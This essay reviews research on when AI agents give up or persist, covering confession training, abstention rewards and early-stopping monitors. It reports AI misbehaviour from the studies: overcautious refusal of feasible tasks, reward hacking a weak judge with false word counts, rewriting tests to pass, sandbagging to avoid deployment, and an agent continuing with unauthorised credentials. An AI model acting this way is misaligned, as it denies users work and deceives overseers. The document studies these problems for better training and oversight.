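Stopping a struggling agent early might save time. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm when a run starts to look unlike successful ones, for instance because the agent keeps writing that it will try a different approach or the screen has stopped changing. They then calculated what would have happened if every alarm had ended the run.

| Successful runs that the alarm would end | Tokens saved | Tasks solved |
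|---|---|---|
| None (no alarm) | 0% | 80.3% |
| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% |

At the 10 percent setting, the alarm would save more than a quarter of the tokens but would end work on about 29 tasks that the agent went on to solve. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the user values a solved task. Stopping early looks more attractive for an agent that charges by the token than for one that prepares someone's tax return.

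The researchers also tried passing the runs that triggered the alarm to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, instead of ending them. Opus could send the executor a short correction or have it make a new plan. The number of tasks solved rose from 290 to 305. Part of that gain probably came from having a second try, because an agent that fails a task sometimes solves it the next time without help.

A step limit also ends runs that might have succeeded. A limit of 50 steps instead of 100 would have lost about 12 of the 290 solved tasks. Of the six runs that reached the 100-step limit, four were repeating themselves and two were still making progress.

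### A research project that lasted 65 seconds

AI agents do sometimes stop too early. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight agents. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions and controls its steps. The agents had to take each question from a first idea through experiments to a written and reviewed report, without human help.

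In one run, an agent based on Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, said what would disprove it and ended its turn after about 65 seconds. Its last message included "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiment and delivered no result, so it scored 0.

An AI judge labeled the failures in all 800 runs using a list of 45 patterns, including stopping early. Stopping early, endlessly adjusting minor settings, and sticking with a failed approach together made up about 390 of the 12,712 labels, or 3 percent, so stopping early must account for less than that. By contrast, in 660 of the 800 runs the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then delivered the report without fixing it.

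These figures depend on the judge, which agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. The researchers are less confident about the group of patterns that includes early stopping, because experts found those patterns harder to label consistently.

Agents can also give up on part of a task, which a count of abandoned tasks would miss. In one case, an agent had to recover hidden physical quantities from data in six problems, and its score was the average of the six. It scored −12.1 on one problem and noted that this was holding down its average. After one failed attempt to improve that score, the agent concluded that there wasn't enough data. It then worked on a problem where it was already beating the published result, and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79.

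That added about 0.07 to the average, while improving the worst score by a tenth would have added 0.20. The agent may have been right that the data were too limited, but one attempt was weak evidence for dropping the problem that mattered most.

### Credit for doing nothing

Some scoring rules reward an agent that never tries. OSWorld counts a correct refusal as a success, so an agent that called all 361 tasks infeasible would be right on 27 of them and score 7.5 percent. Even the weak agent scored far higher than that, so the rule does little harm to the ranking.

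The problem grows with the share of infeasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a combined score that gives a point for completing a feasible task or stopping on an infeasible one. One of their four test sets, tau-bench, has agents serve retail and airline customers and contributed 165 feasible tasks and 107 infeasible ones. An agent that always stopped would score 107 out of 272, or 39.3 percent, which is higher than the 37.1 percent scored by the best of the nine models working alone.

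Publishing both error rates would prevent this. The program's rate of wrongly continuing would be 0 percent, but its rate of wrongly stopping would be 100 percent, so readers could see that it isn't a good agent.

Another fix is to require a reason. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) paired feasible tasks with blocked versions of them. In one blocked version, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have contradictory requirements, and some look feasible until the agent reads a particular record partway through. The agent is right to start those and should stop once it finds the obstacle.

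To score on a blocked task, an agent must identify the real obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and formally abandon the task for the correct reason. It scores on a feasible task only by solving it. An agent that refused every task without investigating would score zero on both kinds.

The researchers also check that the agent itself decided to stop. In one version of the test, a simple count would have credited the agent with abandoning 53 of 64 blocked tasks, but the harness had written all of those refusals.

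In a baseline test on tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of the 64 blocked tasks but met every requirement in only 26. An agent that recognizes a task is impossible may not stop and say so, as the desktop executor also showed. Continuing can do more harm than wasting tokens. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one case, an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

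### When only refusals count

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the agent by changing its harness, not the model's weights. Automated searches proposed changes to the instructions and stopping rules and kept the version with the highest score. One search scored versions only on blocked tasks, while another used both blocked and feasible tasks.

Counting only blocked tasks seemed to work very well on the tasks used for the search. The share of blocked tasks that the agent handled correctly rose from 45 to 94 percent in the terminal and from 42 to 61 percent in retail. The researchers then tried the retail harnesses on 32 new blocked tasks and 32 new feasible ones.

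| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 19 |
| Chosen on blocked tasks only | 8 | 9 |
| Chosen on both | 10 | 19 |

The harness chosen on blocked tasks alone was no better than the original at handling new blocked tasks, and it solved 9 feasible tasks, compared with the original's 19. Testing it only on blocked tasks would have missed that drop. Each task ran just once, so the difference between 8 and 10 on the blocked tasks means little, but the drop on feasible tasks is harder to attribute to luck.

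A harness can solve fewer tasks for reasons other than giving up, though. Each terminal harness had three attempts at each of 45 feasible tasks, or 135 in total. The one chosen on blocked tasks refused without good reason in six attempts and succeeded in 75, while the one chosen on both kinds of task refused once and succeeded in 86. The five extra refusals can explain at most five of the difference of 11 successes. Some other change to the harness must have made the agent worse at the work, or luck played a part.

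The two searches started independently and the agent's behavior varied from run to run, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of score caused the difference. Still, it gives developers a reason to include feasible tasks whenever they reward refusals.

### Does lenient scoring make agents give up?

None of these four studies shows that lenient scoring caused a deployed agent to give up. To establish that, researchers would have to train copies of the same agent with different amounts of credit for admitting failure, then compare how many feasible tasks each copy abandons. Cheng, Kumar, Fei and their colleagues tested models that were already trained, and Chen and colleagues changed only the harness. Scoring can have this effect on short questions, as it did in the small models that collapsed into abstention, but that isn't evidence about why a commercial agent stopped.

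If anything, the speculation in these studies is that training makes models give up too rarely. Cheng and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3.1 model wrongly continued more often than a smaller one, because it tended to offer partial answers and alternatives instead of stopping. They suggest that its training rewarded staying engaged over refusing, but this is a guess because they didn't examine the training. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, so size alone doesn't determine how often a model wrongly continues.

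Time and computing limits may also have contributed to early stopping. Fei and colleagues gave every run a fixed budget and say they can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely for the agent that stopped after only 65 seconds.

Its last message suggests a simpler explanation, that it behaved as if a person were waiting to reply. In another Qwen3.7-Max run with a similar ending, the agent started a forecasting job in the background and asked what the user wanted it to focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, so the software shut the job down before it produced a result. Developers could easily test this explanation by telling the agent that no further messages will come and rerunning the same tasks.

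## Can training reward honest reports without rewarding failure?

When one score covers both the work and the report on it, any credit for admitting failure also reduces the penalty for failing. Developers can avoid this by scoring the two separately, as OpenAI did in a method it calls confessions. They can also keep one score and require the model to do something to earn the credit, such as identifying what makes a task impossible.

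### Two outputs, two scores

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each of them, and notes anything it was unsure about.
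4. A separate judge model scores the confession for honesty, by checking how complete and accurate it is.
5. The training software uses the answer's score to adjust only how the model answers, and the confession's score to adjust only how it confesses.

In a simplified version, a passing answer and an honest confession each earn 1 point:

| What the model does | Answer | Honest confession | Dishonest confession |
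|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tries and fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails on purpose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and fools the grader | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An honest confession earns 1 point in every row, so a model that fails on purpose loses the point for the answer and gains nothing. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success and the effort takes away 0.3 points. Under a single score that gives 0.8 for an admitted failure, trying is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the model does better to quit and take the 0.8. Under separate scores, the answer is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average if the model tries and 0 if it quits, so the model does better to try.

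The drawback is that the answer itself may still be a bluff. The user sees a confession only if the developer asks for one and passes it on.

The separation also isn't complete, because the model uses the same weights to answer and to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training those weights for honesty could, in theory, make the model worse at its tasks. Its method puts honest reporting in a small set of extra weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main work. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, which is the right comparison for detecting such a decline, but its article doesn't give a figure for performance on the main tasks.

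### How often the model kept quiet

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, made-up facts and broken instructions. The probability that the model broke an instruction without confessing averaged 4.4 percent across the tests.

The 4.4 percent is the share of all cases, not just those with violations, in which the model broke an instruction and didn't admit it. In 1,000 cases, that is 44 unadmitted violations. If the model broke an instruction in 500 of those cases, it failed to admit about 9 percent of its violations, but if it did so in only 100, it failed to admit about 44 percent. We therefore can't tell from the average how far to trust a confession that reports no violations.

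OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion, for example when the model didn't realize it had made a mistake and so couldn't confess it. (ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* attributes all of them to confusion, which is slightly too strong.)

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model rarely accused itself falsely even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. But the tests mostly tempted the model to misbehave, not to lie about it afterward, so they are weaker evidence that training stops a model from lying than that it makes confessions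 more thorough.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted the label. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model's rate of reporting that it had missed the word counts rose to nearly 100 percent.

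Barak and colleagues think this happened because the truth is easier to tell than an elaborate lie, and easier for a judge to confirm. Once a confession points to a sentence and gives its real length, even a weak judge has only one thing to check. That seems plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so we can't tell how much of the rise the training caused.

### Cheating, confessing and keeping both rewards

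The weak point is the last row of the score table, where a model that cheats and confesses gets 2 points, the same as one that does the work. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for cheating.

They give the example of a coding problem that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving and a 50 percent chance of passing by a trick. If a dishonest confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty pays as long as the judge accepts an honest one more than half the time. Suppose it accepts 80 percent of them. The average scores are then:

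| Behavior | Answer | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, honest report | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Trick, then denial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trick, then confession | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Training favors using the trick and then confessing. The warehouse worker who could report himself without being punished had the same incentive, and he left the guard off his machine.

Subtracting points when the model confesses to a trick doesn't work in this example, whatever the size of the deduction. The deduction would have to exceed 0.4 to make the honest attempt a better choice than tricking and confessing, but above 0.3 the model does better by denying the trick. ML Safety Newsletter similarly warns that developers who use confessions to train misbehavior away may select for models that hide it. It reports that the researchers kept confession training and ordinary task training on separate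 examples for this reason.

OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved this, and presents confessions as a way to find bad behavior, not prevent it. But developers can act on what they find without penalizing the confession. In the comments under the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, one reader suggested treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. If several confessions describe the same trick, the developers can repair the grader. Suppose the repair cuts the trick's chance of passing from 50 percent to 5. Tricking the grader and confessing now earns 0.85, less than the 0.9 for an honest attempt. The confession has led to a higher standard for the work without penalizing the model for confessing, which is roughly what a good blameless review does for an engineering team.

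Another commenter worried that a model might confess to minor faults and leave out a serious one. Suppose it has tampered with a measurement, and the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5 percent chance that the judge will misunderstand and mark the confession as inaccurate. The model then scores better by confessing only to a spelling mistake. For honesty to score better, the penalty for being caught hiding the tampering would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for being misunderstood.

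In reply, Barak and colleagues said they were shaping the score to penalize such omissions heavily, and exploring whether to give the judge more computing power than the model it judges. They also said confessions need more study before deployment. Heavy penalties should work well against tricks that a judge could plausibly discover, but they will do less about tampering that no judge would notice, because a penalty that never applies doesn't change the average score.

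### Credit for naming what is missing

Training with confessions rewards honesty about any result. Another approach rewards stopping only when the model can show that the task is impossible. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this for questions with missing information. In one example, a problem defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The right response is to say "I don't know" and explain that *y* is undefined.

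Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the scores were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", names the missing piece | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", doesn't name it | −1 | 0.3 |

The −1 penalty for declining an answerable question matters when the model can't tell whether a question is answerable. Suppose it assigns equal probability to both cases. If the question is answerable, the model has a 70 percent chance of getting it right, and if it isn't, an 80 percent chance of naming the missing piece. Answering earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average. Abstaining would earn 0.43 without the penalty, but earns −0.07 with it.

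Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first showed it worked examples of good abstentions, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70 percent answerable and 30 percent unanswerable questions. These are their results on a test set of about 2,900 questions, in percent:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the missing piece |
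|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained on both, no penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained on both, penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The penalty cut the share of answerable questions that the model gave up on from more than a third to a fifth, but it also made the model fail to identify some unanswerable ones.

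Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model's accuracy of 48.8 percent. But the same model trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5 percent and almost never abstained. Learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points from that level.

Giving the model extra credit for naming the missing piece helped only a little. The model named it on 55.1 percent of unanswerable questions with the credit and 50.2 percent without it. When the researchers kept the credit but left out the worked examples, the share fell to 8.5 percent. The model seems to have learned to explain itself mostly by imitating those examples.

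This rule rewards a model for recognizing that nobody could answer a question, but not for recognizing that a question is too hard for the model itself, and this limit matters for agents. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard but answerable problem, guessing earns 0.1 on average and an honest "I don't know" earns −1. Used alone, the rule would teach a model to bluff on tasks that are possible but beyond its ability.

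### Keeping rare successes alive

A model also needs a way to back out of tasks that are merely too hard. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, *c* for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, with no labels showing which tasks were too hard. Here *c* plays the same role as the credit for admission, and ordinary training again went wrong. In mazes where an agent could either reach the goal or retreat to an easy safe square, the agent retreated every time at every value of *c* they tried that was 0.3 or higher, although every maze had a solution. At 0.1, it stopped retreating.

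The researchers kept the same order of preference but changed what the training maximizes. Let *S* be the probability of success on a task and *E* the probability of error. Ordinary training maximizes the average score. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − *c*) log *S* + *c* log(1 − *E*)

The logarithm makes a success count for much more when successes are rare. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the agent succeeds 1 percent of the time and otherwise nearly always falls back. Raising its success rate to 2 percent, with errors unchanged, adds 0.006 to the average score, the same as going from 50 to 51 percent. Under the new formula, going from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.42, while going from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.01. An agent that has almost stopped trying has a strong incentive to try again, if it still succeeds occasionally during training.

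They then trained language models on math problems with five values of *c* from 0 to 0.8. A single model learned all five, with prompt instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, their 4B model gave wrong answers 8.9 percent of the time at its most cautious setting and 79.1 percent at its boldest. The share of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting.

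Given those figures, the cautious setting must have declined at least 73 percent of the problems. The bold setting got nearly all of those problems wrong, so abstaining lost few correct answers. This response to an instruction is also much larger than the one Mohamadi and colleagues got by stating varying penalties to a single model. Whether a model learns to respond to stated stakes may depend on how it is trained.

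The same model had trained only on math, but some of what it learned about abstaining carried over to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions from history, medicine and other fields, and scored from 0 to 1 how well its abstentions matched the questions that called for them. The score rose from 0.47 at a credit of 0.2 to 0.68 at 0.8. A standard instruction-following model of similar size scored 0.59, so only the more cautious settings improved on it.

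Their test with the game Minesweeper comes closest to an agent's task. The model uncovers squares over 12 turns. Hitting a mine is an error, clearing the board is a success, and surviving without clearing it is a fallback. The researchers tested each version on 500 new boards that were meant to be solvable within the 12 turns:

| Credit for surviving | Cleared | Hit a mine | Survived without clearing |
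|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

With a credit of 0.5, the share of unfinished games barely changed, but the model hit far fewer mines and cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that safe play leads to positions that are easier to win. Without credit, the model took more fatal risks late in the game, when a gamble was its only chance of scoring. The 10-point gain is too large to be luck in the choice of boards, though another training run might have given a different result. A model given ordinary training with the same credit cleared no boards.

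So credit for a fallback doesn't have to make an agent give up. But uncovering a few squares and then playing safe takes little work. The researchers haven't tried the method on coding agents or long tasks, where quitting early would save much more effort.

### Letting something else decide when to stop

Developers can also leave the model's training unchanged and use a separate program to stop the model early. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a model's internal activity while it reasons and estimate the chance that its final answer will be right. The program ends the attempt when this estimate falls below a chosen value for abstaining. If that value is 0.3, the program stops any attempt with an estimated chance below 30 percent.

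The model gets no reward for stopping, so it can't learn to stop for the reward. The researchers prove that, with a perfect estimate, this rule scores at least as well on average as either never stopping or always abstaining.

They tested it on math problems that all had answers, so every stop gave up on something solvable, at least in principle. On a set of olympiad problems, they set the threshold so that the program stopped 90 percent of attempts:

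| Model | Accuracy with no stopping | Accuracy on the 10% it finished | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

These high accuracies come with a sharp drop in the number of problems solved. Out of 100 problems, Qwen2.5 solves 43 if nothing stops it and about 9 under this rule, so the program ended about 34 attempts that would have succeeded. This may suit someone who can pass the other 90 problems to a stronger model, but it works poorly for someone who can't. A lower threshold would stop fewer attempts.

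The rule can also make a model quit too soon when it is about to get useful information. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3 and a coding agent has a 25 percent chance of success. It is about to run a test that is equally likely to show that its chance is 50 percent or zero. Under the rule, the agent stops now and earns 0.3. If it ran the test first and continued only if its chance was 50 percent, it would earn an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, provided that running the test doesn't reduce the reward. Davidov and colleagues recognize that waiting can be valuable in this way. This matters more for agents than for models solving equations, because agents can often run a quick test before giving up.

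### Impossible tasks in developers' own training

Before it published the confessions work, OpenAI had already trained GPT-5, a commercial model, on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025), a public report on the model's testing and safety, describes this training. As in *Abstain-R1*, the method works because the developer made the tasks impossible and so knows which admissions are true.

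If training rewards a model for admitting failure whenever a tool is broken, the model may learn to stop at the first error message, even when a second try would have worked. Including tasks with faults the model can work around, and giving no credit for stopping on those, would discourage this.

Developers can also change what an agent is allowed to do without retraining it. ImpossibleBench (2025), a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, gives coding agents tests that contradict their written instructions. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by rewriting the tests. Explicitly allowing agents to stop and flag the problem for a person substantially reduced cheating in some models. Some cheating may therefore happen because agents have no acceptable way to stop, as with the desktop agent that was told to use its failure command only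 for lost connections. To find out whether this option also leads agents to stop unnecessarily, researchers have to offer it on tasks with sound tests and count how often agents use it.

### "Could not" or "did not try"?

All of these methods are most reliable when somebody knows whether the task was possible. Most real tasks don't come with that information. If an agent spends ten minutes on a bug and reports that it couldn't fix it, the grader has to decide whether the bug was too hard or the agent didn't try.

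A grader who wants to tell inability from lack of effort needs to know why an agent failed, and the agent's own account may not reveal this. One test in Barak and colleagues' follow-up looked for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. This was the only test on which confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit. In the comments, Barak and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

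Explanations for abstaining have a similar problem. Before answering "I don't know", the math model trained by Arora and colleagues wrote that it might need "more advanced mathematical tools". That may have been an accurate assessment, but since the grader scored only the outcome, it may also have been a phrase that tended to come before a rewarded abstention.

A grader could measure effort by counting things such as the tests an agent ran or the approaches it tried. But an agent that earns credit for five approaches can learn to make five half-hearted ones. Comparing several attempts at the same task is harder to game. If three of eight attempts succeed, the task was feasible, and the grader could give less credit to the five that stopped. But this would also penalize an agent that worked hard and had bad luck. And if all eight attempts stop early, the grader can't tell the task from an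 impossible one.

Developers could have an expert try a random sample of the tasks the model abandoned. If the expert finishes 20 out of 50, those 20 were feasible, though the expert may be more capable than the model. A better test of the model's own ability would be to give it the same tasks again, with more time and no credit for stopping. If it then completes a task reliably, it gave up on that task too early.
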